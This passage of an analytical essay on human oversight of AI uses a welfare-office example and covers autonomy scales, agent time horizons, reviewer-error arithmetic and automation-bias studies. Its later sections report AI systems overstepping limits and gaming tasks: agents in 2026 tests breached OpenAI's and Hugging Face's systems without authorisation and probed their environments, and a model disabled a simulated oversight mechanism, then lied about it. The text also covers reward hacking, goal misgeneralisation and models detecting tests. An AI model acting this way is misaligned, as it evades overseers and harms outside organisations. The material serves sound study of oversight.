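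### Whose personal autonomy does an official protect?

The EU expert group derived oversight partly from respect for personal autonomy, without showing how an overseer would protect it. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2022) criticises guidelines for using "autonomy" for everything from freedom from manipulation to authority over a driverless car, since these need different measures. She usefully divides personal autonomy into authenticity, which means having beliefs, values and motives that are one's own, and agency, which means being able to act on them and having worthwhile options.

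AI can threaten authenticity when recommendation systems exploit people's weaknesses, or when people gradually come to want whatever a system shows them. It can threaten agency when a biased system denies people healthcare, or when people lose the competence to make decisions they have handed to machines.

The suspension damages the carer's agency, because without the money she may have to go back to work instead of looking after her father. It doesn't affect the authenticity of her choices, since the wish to look after him is still her own. An official who notices the mistake and reverses it gives her back the option of caring for him. But a more accurate agent would never have taken that option away, so the official protects her agency only insofar as he corrects errors.

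An official can even reduce her personal autonomy. She could plan her life around the benefit because its rules were predictable. Planning becomes harder if an official may depart from those rules whenever a case seems unusual to him. His discretion would help her more if he could use it only in her favour, or if she could invoke it herself.

The European group's principle of autonomy favours the official, much as the expert group's question about end-users did. Under the principle, systems should be transparent and predictable so that "users" can intervene or terminate them. Judging claims also maintains the official's competence to make decisions, which Prunkl worries people may lose. But he can't exercise the carer's autonomy for her. To govern her own life, she needs a warning before the money stops, the reason for the decision and time to answer.

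Oversight has a different weakness when the concern is manipulation, because a supervisor who only watches what a recommendation system does won't learn whether the people affected would endorse their decisions. Prunkl draws on the philosopher John Christman, for whom a decision is authentic if the person wouldn't feel alienated from it after critical reflection. Applying this test requires asking the people affected, since observing their behaviour doesn't show whether they would endorse the decision.

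### The benefits program and the parcel depot

If oversight is owed to people because of what others decide about them, the benefits program needs oversight as much as the AI agent does. The carer has the same claim to a hearing in both cases.

An AI system that runs a parcel depot at night might choose routes, reorder work when a conveyor belt jams, and reassign vans without asking anyone. It would have far more system autonomy than the benefits program, but its mistakes would mostly send parcels to the wrong town, and parcels, unlike people, are not owed a hearing. The depot may still need a person with a stop button if robot arms move near the staff, but for safety reasons. If the same system also set the packers' pace and selected the slowest for dismissal, it would be managing people, and the dignity argument would apply to that part of its work.

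The boundary between decisions about people and decisions about things isn't sharp, since a lost parcel may contain someone's insulin. The European group makes it harder to draw by asking for human intervention in "matters that concern human beings and their environment", which would cover the water boiler. A requirement limited to decisions that assess a person or determine what she may have or do better fits the group's own contrast with the automation of production.

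This version also covers systems that only advise. Loi and colleagues pointed out that the draft EU guidelines defined AI as something that acts in the physical or digital world. Many of the statistical models that the guidelines seemed to address don't act in this sense, because they only assist human decision-makers. The fraud model is one of these. A rule that depends on how independently a machine acts would require little of the office, although the investigator may follow the score without much thought. If the rule is based on the claimant's interest in the outcome, it applies just as much when the model only advises.

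Loi and colleagues also asked why the draft wanted people to be able to opt out of some kinds of scoring only when AI was involved. Insurers have long used actuarial tables, and schools give grades. They wondered whether opting out would mean being judged by someone who ignored statistical knowledge, and who would bear the consequences if, for example, a person without a credit score couldn't get a loan. More generally, they asked why AI should have to meet different standards from other practices that serve the same purpose. On the view that oversight is owed to people, the standards should be the same, because a claimant whose case is rejected unheard has the same complaint whether a clerk or a machine rejected it. This view goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only automated decisions.

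### Blame, indifference and the wish for a machine

Putting a person into the process can make matters worse for that person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The European group asked whether people would play this role among "autonomous" devices. Kozlovski cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018 with a test driver on board. Besides the driver, the candidates for blame were the designers, the engineers, the company and the legislators who allowed the car on the road.

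Defenders of meaningful human control can answer that the tracing condition rules out this arrangement. In Kozlovski's account, the test driver counts as responsible only if she had suitable training and the system made it technically feasible for her to act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a pilot should check before take-off whether the aircraft's systems will let her do what she ought to do, and that designers should make this check possible. If she couldn't have known about a fault, responsibility moves back to the designers or to others who built and maintained the system.

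For the official, this would mean asking how long she has for each file, whether she can see the evidence, and whether a reversal takes effect before the rent is due. This solution works in principle, but an official who needs her salary may take the job even if the answers are bad. More of the responsibility should then lie with whoever decided she would confirm two hundred suspensions a day.

People can also treat each other as objects. A welfare clerk who rejects claims by postcode shows no more respect than a model that has learned to do the same. This objection came up in the weapons debate, after Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted ones, fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replied that the distinction is illusory, so respect can't be what makes autonomous weapons worse.

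The objection is right that a human decision-maker doesn't guarantee respect. But the carer can reproach the clerk, ask him to explain himself and complain to his superior, and each of these assumes that he could have treated her better. How much that is worth depends on whether anyone acts on the complaint. The objection does little to weaken the idea that people are owed a hearing, since it suggests that offices without computers have often failed to provide one. It does more to weaken guidelines that treat a human presence as enough.

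Some people may also prefer a machine. Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control, because a machine can be faster and more accurate and lacks certain human weaknesses. A self-driving car, for example, can't be drunk. A claimant might likewise prefer a machine if an official has humiliated her before, or if she would rather not explain an illness to someone who lives in her town.

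The dignity argument can allow for this, because it requires only that human intervention be possible. The European group's principle of autonomy also protects people's ability to choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions, so it would be odd to force a hearing on someone who doesn't want one. Her choice has to be real, though, and it isn't if an automated decision takes a day and a human one takes three months. She also can't waive oversight for other people. If the agent has misread her hospital address, it has probably misread others, so the office still needs someone to look for those errors.

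## The view that AI agents raise a new kind of concern

An official checking an AI agent for errors normally assumes that the agent won't interfere. This assumption is safe with older machines. Reading a boiler's gauge doesn't make the boiler fail, and a benefits program can't find a way around an instruction to stop. Some researchers argue that capable AI agents are different because they can pursue a goal by steps their makers didn't choose, including steps their overseers have forbidden.

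### The Asilomar principle

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published 23 principles for AI after a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Under the principle on human control, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and should do so to serve objectives people have chosen. The principle includes no duty to monitor the system afterwards. If the head of the welfare office knowingly lets the agent suspend payments at night, she complies with it, so the principle is closer to having a human in command than a human in the loop.

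In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked several researchers what the principle meant. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, wasn't sure what would violate it, since people build AI systems and so in some sense delegate every decision to them. He took it to mean that people should have decided which decisions the machine makes. For example, the person controlling a walking robot doesn't decide where each foot lands, but someone has accepted that the robot will do this as long as it doesn't conflict with a higher command.

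Greene expected the principle to be much harder to apply to machines that act in flexible, open-ended ways. An employer who asks someone to solve a problem doesn't also tell them not to murder anyone or spend all the company's money. Greene asked how one could delegate anything to such a machine "without delegating everything", when so many important limits go unstated.

Suppose the office tells the AI agent to clear a backlog of high-scoring claims, and the agent suspends everyone who takes more than a week to answer a letter. If handing over the task counts as delegating every step, the office delegated this one too, and the principle forbids nothing. If the office delegates only the steps it has considered, it has to think of every step in advance, which defeats the purpose of using an agent. A sensible compromise would be to delegate kinds of decisions, for example by letting the agent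 choose which records to check but not what counts as a failure to reply, though this works only if the agent stays within those limits.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, doubt that people can set limits that will hold for every agent. They worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They define an AI agent as software that can make plans to suit its context in an environment that isn't fully predictable, and they sort systems into five levels by how much of the program a trained model controls:

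1. In a simple processor, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. In a router, the model chooses between paths that developers wrote.
3. In a tool call, the model also determines how a function runs, for example by choosing its inputs.
4. In a multi-step agent, the model decides which of the available functions to run, when to run them, and whether to continue.
5. In a fully autonomous agent, the model writes new code and runs it.

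Mitchell and colleagues then reviewed product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news stories to find the values people invoke when promoting or criticising agents. For each of 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety, they considered how the benefits and risks change from level to level. They concluded that the risks to people grow as people give up control, and they were most worried about safety. Steps that seem harmless individually can combine into a harmful sequence, and errors accumulate when nobody checks the work between steps.

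That is a reason for caution at every level, but it doesn't explain why developers should treat the top level as off limits. The paper's best reason for doing so is in its discussion of security. At the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can block it from communicating with third parties, for example. An agent that writes and runs its own code can keep finding new ways to act, so it could create breaches that developers never foresaw and set no limits against.

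A review of this kind can show that a harm is plausible, but not how often it happens. Mitchell and colleagues find that some benefits, including efficiency and practical assistance, may also grow with autonomy, but they see no clear benefit in full autonomy. People who hope that human-level AI will help to end hunger or climate change would disagree. Mitchell and colleagues respond that even such a system should remain under some human control.

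The proposal also leaves unclear which systems it would prohibit. Many coding agents write and run programs. In the introduction, Mitchell and colleagues describe a fully autonomous agent as one that does this "beyond predefined constraints", but their list of levels omits that condition. A coding agent that can only change files in one folder may therefore not count as fully autonomous. The prohibition would then depend less on whether an agent writes code than on whether anything reliably confines it.

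Their historical example instead supports the view that oversight is an old demand on automation. In 1980, American warning computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people recognised the false alarm by comparing several warning systems. This is a good argument for having people check a machine whose mistakes could start a war, but those computers had malfunctioned and were not choosing how to pursue a goal.

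### Loss of control, and how sure experts are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts and published in February 2026, defines "loss of control" as scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that disobeys an official and is then switched off would not meet this definition.

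The experts think three conditions would have to hold. The system would need the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. The welfare office can do most about the third. Even a very capable agent with a harmful propensity could do only limited damage if it could access only one register and a letter template.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI system can have a propensity to undermine human control without having a will of its own. A person could instruct it to do so, but the more common worry is misalignment, a tendency to act against what developers, users or society intend. This can happen when developers reward an imperfect substitute for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right,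 but did not make the answers right more often.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still navigate well, so this was not incompetence in the usual sense. The agent had learned to pursue a goal that nobody had intended, and its behaviour during training had not revealed this.

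The experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. The report concludes that the systems of the time lacked those abilities but showed early signs of them in laboratories. In one test, a model told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. Because the instruction encouraged such behaviour, the test is better evidence of what models can do than of what they tend to do.

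The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. The report found insufficient evidence to determine whether current abilities and propensities would develop into a risk of loss of control. It covers research published before December 2025, so it does not consider the incidents of the following summer.

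### What scales of autonomy measure

Legal definitions of AI mention autonomy but don't set levels of it. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and adds that systems vary in their autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same definition. The Act's preamble describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, and excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. The fraud model and the AI agent meet both definitions, and the thermostat presumably meets neither. The benefits program is probably outside the EU definition, but the OECD's explanation includes "knowledge-based approaches", which might cover it.

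Engineers have made finer distinctions for cars. SAE International, a professional association, publishes a scale of driving automation that runs from 0 to 5. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 it helps with both while the driver supervises. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. At level 4 it needs no driver within those conditions, such as a mapped district in good weather. At level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could.

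For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed a scale based on the role left to the user:

1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
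4. As an approver, the user is involved only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action.
5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts this scale and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

The table places the four example systems on these scales. Neither the vehicle scale nor the user-role scale was designed for thermostats or benefit payments, so some placements are only analogies.

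| System | Vehicle scale | User's role | Model's control of the program | What the system can choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 4 | Observer (5) | No model | Nothing beyond on or off |
| Benefits program | 4 | Observer (5) | No model | Nothing, since the rules fix each payment |
| Fraud model | 1 | Operator (1) | Router (2) | A score, which decides whether a claim goes to an investigator |
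| AI agent whose suspensions an official confirms | About 3 | Approver (4) | Multi-step agent (4) | Which records to check, in what order, and what to write |
| AI agent that suspends payments unattended | 4 | Observer (5) | Multi-step agent (4) | The same, and whether to suspend |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. On the user-role scale, the thermostat has as much autonomy as an agent that stops people's income overnight, because nobody is involved in either case. They use "agency" for the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the available tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision.

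Other scales combine breadth and independence. A car at level 4 on the vehicle scale already drives without anyone ready to take over, so level 5 adds only more places and conditions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes a scale that runs from automating a single task, to a range of tasks, to all tasks without oversight or control. The step from one task to several adds breadth, but the top level also requires independence.

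The levels that Mitchell and colleagues propose mostly measure how far the system chooses the means to its goal. The research assistant that Feng and colleagues use as their example can run code at all five of their user-role levels, even when the user makes every important decision. If running its own code makes an agent fully autonomous, the same assistant can be at the bottom of the user-role scale and the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. None of these scales directly grades the choice of goals, although ISO/IEC reserves the word "autonomous" for systems that can change their own goal or domain of use.

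A rule that requires more oversight for more autonomous systems is ambiguous, because "autonomous" has several meanings. If it means operating without human intervention, the rule covers a thermostat. If it means being able to take many kinds of action, the rule covers an agent with many tools, even if an official has to approve each use. The argument that agents raise a new kind of concern depends mainly on agents choosing their own means and having a wide enough range of actions to interfere with their own controls. The concern is greater when an agent also operates without intervention, because nobody may be watching when it interferes.

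### How long agents can work

The best-known measure of how much work an agent can do unaided is the time horizon estimated by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer time horizons.

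An agent with a horizon of 16 hours may finish its task in much less time than that, and the figure gives little information about what happens in the half of attempts that fail. A welfare office could hardly accept a success rate of 50%. METR's tasks are also mostly technical, with a clear test of success, whereas deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline is not a technical task and has no such test.

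The measure also describes what a model is able to do, not what it is allowed to do. The office could use a model with a very long horizon and still require confirmation of every suspension, while a thermostat can run for years without having a meaningful horizon. The trend still affects oversight, because an agent that can complete longer tasks can take more steps between human checks, which leaves the person checking with more to reconstruct.

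### The incidents of 2026

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI compromised parts of the company's own research systems and of Hugging Face's in July 2026. A METR report based on six days at OpenAI's offices, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face over several days without authorisation. Also in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

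The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents was limited because OpenAI chose which week in July it covered (Greenblatt, 2026) and redacted parts of the report. The investigators say that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they indicate otherwise.

OpenAI's incident was serious, but it was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term, because the company could stop the runs and recover its systems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) plots 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, and divides them into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. On a graduated scale like this, an incident can count as a partial loss of control even if people regain control within days.

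The evidence that the agents acquired goals of their own is mixed. OpenAI says the main cause of the incident was the agents' attempts to cheat on their assigned tasks by finding solutions elsewhere. The models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". On this evidence, the agents were pursuing an assigned goal by means that no person had chosen. But OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group, which is closer to pursuing a goal that nobody set. Other agents declined to take part.

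### Ordinary faults, or a new kind of failure?

Existing concepts are enough to describe all this. OpenAI (2026) first announced the matter under the heading "Security" and called it a security incident. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, emphasises missed warnings and weak governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs of trouble. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. Safety engineers have long treated accidents as failures to keep a system within its limits, whether the system is a chemical plant or a computer.

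OpenAI's account gives this reading considerable support. The company had not applied its customer safeguards to these tests or run its monitoring of models' written reasoning on them. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it was using by late August, after it had studied the incident, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. With the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had also asked these agents to exploit software, so hacking is a less surprising failure in them than it would be in an agent that checks benefit claims. These details fit the argument of *AI as Normal Technology* that restricted access and monitoring can provide much of the control needed.

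A security fault can explain how an agent got out of its environment, but not why it tried to. Such faults usually matter because an outsider may exploit them, and in this case the product itself exploited them. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the limits of the agents' environment both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the probing. In at least one case, the model described an action as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, and the agent went ahead anyway. The written reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour, but it makes it less likely that the agent simply misunderstood the task. The news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

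The hundredfold reduction supports both sides. It suggests that fairly ordinary measures, which the company already had available, are effective. But instructions to a model, when they work, change what it tends to do and don't physically prevent it from acting otherwise. A boiler needs no such instructions, because it has no tendency to tamper with its own pressure gauge.

An investigator writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence calls the incident a major warning shot. A reader replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, since hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help with that. This explanation is plausible, but the concern remains. The view that agents raise a new concern requires only that pursuing an ordinary goal hard can lead a system to undermine its oversight, even without malice or a goal as strange as reaching the coin's old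 location.

Whether this is a difference of kind depends on which systems one compares. A thermostat works against people in a sense, because it runs the burner longer if somebody opens a window. But it cannot stop anyone from switching it off, because it controls only the burner. An agent with many tools may be able to affect its own restrictions, and if it searches widely enough for ways to finish a task, it may get around a restriction much as it would get around a missing file. How much a system controls and how many methods it considers both increase by degrees, so no single feature separates the agent from the thermostat.

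For the overseer, though, the gradual change has an abrupt effect. Bainbridge's plant operators lost their skills and found it hard to stay alert, but the plant didn't change its behavior when they checked it. An overseer who can't assume the same of an AI agent has to ask whether it behaves the same way when she isn't looking. Volkswagen's diesel cars fooled inspectors by detecting emissions tests and polluting less during them, but engineers had written the software to do that, and regulators could hold people responsible for the choice. A misaligned agent may behave differently when checked even though nobody chose to make it do so.

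People, on the other hand, have always evaded their supervisors. Employees hide mistakes and behave better when an inspector visits, so organisations use surprise audits and divide responsibilities. The welfare office could use similar checks on an agent, but it couldn't rely on the same deterrents. An official who broke into another agency's files would risk losing her job and being prosecuted, and neither threat deters software. Still, the reasons for wanting control are familiar, mainly safety and responsibility. In the terms Johnson used for computer ethics, resistance to oversight looks like a new species of an old problem, though nobody had previously needed to consider it when supervising a machine.

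### Observations that would favour each side

After the incident, METR called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, METR's questions include whether investigators can trace the behaviour to particular training runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would reliably deal with the cause. The answers would help decide between the two interpretations.

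If the failures stop when developers correct the configuration, and do not reappear in new forms or on new tasks, "ordinary fault" will look like the better description. It would also support that description, though less decisively, if the behaviour came from a few identifiable flaws in training and disappeared once developers fixed them. This evidence would be weaker because one would also expect an unchosen goal to arise from a flaw in training. Much would depend on whether developers could find the next flaw before it caused harm.

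The claim that agents raise a new concern would gain support if agents with properly configured safeguards continued after a clear instruction to stop, or hid their actions from monitors. It would also gain support if such behaviour became more common as models became more capable, despite better safeguards. A fall in misbehaviour during tests would be weak evidence against the claim as long as models can detect that they are being tested. Records from ordinary use would be more informative if the agents couldn't alter them.

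OpenAI repaired the affected system in early July 2026, after an outage, and within days agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. This would be expected if the repair left the cause in place. But it was not a fair test of whether a well-informed repair would have worked, because the people in charge didn't yet understand what the agents had been doing.

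## Whether people can oversee AI systems: the evidence

The safety argument for human oversight rests on the assumption that overseers prevent more mistakes than they cause. Guideline writers mostly take this for granted. Researchers have tested it with recruiters, bankers, doctors and programmers, among others, and the results are mixed.

### Does adding a person help?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers in which people did a task with and without generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary, to combine studies that used different scales. People who worked with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people who worked alone. In the 171 comparisons that also had results for the AI alone, people working with AI scored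 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Which figure matters depends on how the welfare office investigates claims now. If officials investigate every claim, they would probably do better with help from an AI system. If the AI agent already investigates claims and the office is considering adding an official to check it, the second, discouraging figure is more relevant.

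The same team had found this pattern in 2024, in 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023 that mostly used older kinds of AI. People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the people or the AI alone. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses were in decision tasks, and there were gains in creating content. The combination usually outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. The larger and more recent set of studies doesn't support the idea that the problem was fading, which the 2024 analysis might have suggested because it found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

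These averages are a poor guide to any particular office because results varied enormously between experiments. Most of the experiments also tested collaboration in general, not oversight. The 2026 analysis leaves out simple predictive models, so it probably excludes anything like the fraud model. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for that analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage.

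Changing how people and AI work together might improve the results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and reports that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn. It found tentative evidence that joint results were better in experiments that told participants how their decisions had turned out, which is feedback that an official who never learns which suspensions were wrongful doesn't get.

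### How a careful reviewer can add errors

Human review can make decisions worse if the reviewer overturns too many correct ones. In a hypothetical example, an AI agent makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong, and an official reviews them all. She corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and overturns 5% of the right ones. That fixes 120 errors and misses 80, but it also introduces 490 new ones (5% of 9,800), so 570 decisions are wrong after her review instead of 200.

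If the agent had made 2,000 wrong decisions, the same official would have helped.

| | 200 wrong at first | 2,000 wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions she corrects | 120 | 1,200 |
| Wrong decisions she misses | 80 | 800 |
| Right decisions she overturns | 490 | 400 |
| Errors after review | 570 | 1,200 |

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions she overturns. As a share of all decisions, she removes *e* × *c* errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*. Review therefore reduces errors only if

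*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the first case, the left side is 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012 and the right side is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. In the second, they are 0.12 and 0.04. With this official's rates, review reduces errors only if the agent gets more than about 7.7% of its decisions wrong. At an error rate of 2%, she would make the results worse even if she caught every wrong decision, because she would correct 200 errors and add 490. If she catches 60%, she has to overturn fewer than about 1.2% of the right decisions to reduce the total number of errors.

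A reviewer who was useful when an office bought an AI agent can become harmful as the agent improves, even if she does her job as well as before. She may well get worse too, because people find it hard to stay alert for rare faults, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators.

The rule treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. If all 10,000 decisions are suspensions, the errors the official introduces are payments to people who aren't entitled to them. Her review is then worthwhile if wrongly stopping someone's income is more than about four times as bad as wrongly continuing it, and many people would think it is.

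The office could also have her review only doubtful cases. If it could pick out 1,000 that contained 160 of the 200 errors, she would correct 96 errors and add 42 new ones, reducing the total from 200 to 146. This depends on the office being able to recognise doubtful cases.

### Recruiters and bankers with discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an online experiment from the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, knowing the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The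 applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

One group of 460 participants decided without help. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

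The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

The advice still affected who was successful. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. They showed no gender preference with the fair model and favoured men with the discriminatory one. The discriminatory model also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

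The EU Policy Lab (2025), also part of the Commission, concludes from this experiment that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. But the discriminatory model would probably have discriminated more if it had made the choices alone, since the professionals ignored so much of its advice. They reduced the discrimination, but not by singling out discriminatory advice, since they ignored the fair model's advice just as readily.

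Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, and say that the professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. But those preferences influenced their choices about as much with the fair model as without AI.

The experiment was artificial in ways that could affect the result in either direction. Like some employers, it paid participants for choosing productive applicants but not for being fair, which made following a discriminatory model profitable. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. On the other hand, participants knew that the generic model could discriminate, while an investigator using the fraud model would probably have to find out for herself that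 it could.

### Automation bias

The recruiters trusted the AI too little to benefit from it. The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. People may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

Frequent agreement with a system doesn't prove automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The police may have been deferring to the system, or it may usually have been right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure of automation bias that counts only cases in which someone first judges correctly, then changes their mind after seeing wrong advice.

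Experiments with deliberately wrong advice are more informative than agreement rates. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Wrong recommendations lowered their accuracy when accompanied by brief, easy-to-follow explanations. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. Both results could be right, since explanations may make bad advice more convincing as well as making good advice more useful.

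The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from AI if a correction took extra effort or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Labelling data is a fairly low-stakes task, but offices often create the same difference in effort. If an official can confirm a suspension with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, correcting the agent's mistakes takes more effort than approving them.

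Automation bias isn't always so strong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports rates of 9.0% in a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point and 3.9% in a sample of the general public. The study counted only cases where people followed wrong advice, not cases where they failed to act because the system hadn't prompted them. Researchers also don't agree on what causes automation bias. Time pressure is one possible cause, but its effect may depend on the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*.

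### Supervising AI agents

An investigator using the fraud model considers one score at a time, whereas someone supervising an agent has to judge finished work that she didn't watch it do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers recorded what participants did, where they looked and how confident they felt.

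Participants readily identified faults when something visibly failed, but they often missed silent defects and were still highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, while others saw evidence of it and misinterpreted it. The study is too small to give a reliable rate of missed errors for other kinds of work. But a wrongful suspension is a silent defect to the office, because no error message appears when the agent stops the wrong person's money.

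Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom checked its work less as it kept succeeding. Others didn't notice that they had stopped paying attention until the AI made an obvious mistake, such as citing an article that didn't exist.

Asking users to approve each step doesn't reliably stop an AI agent from going further than they asked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users who had to decide during the task approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond their request, or 40%. Refusing the other 60% is valuable if users rarely block useful actions. In an initial sample of 94 people, rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approval during the task, although only 16 people were in the group that wrote rules.

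Outside experiments, users may not read the requests at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reported incidents involving agents and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, since it could otherwise send hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. Incident reports leave out the occasions when review worked, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they monitored an agent depended on the apparent risk, their trust in it, and how tired or busy they were.

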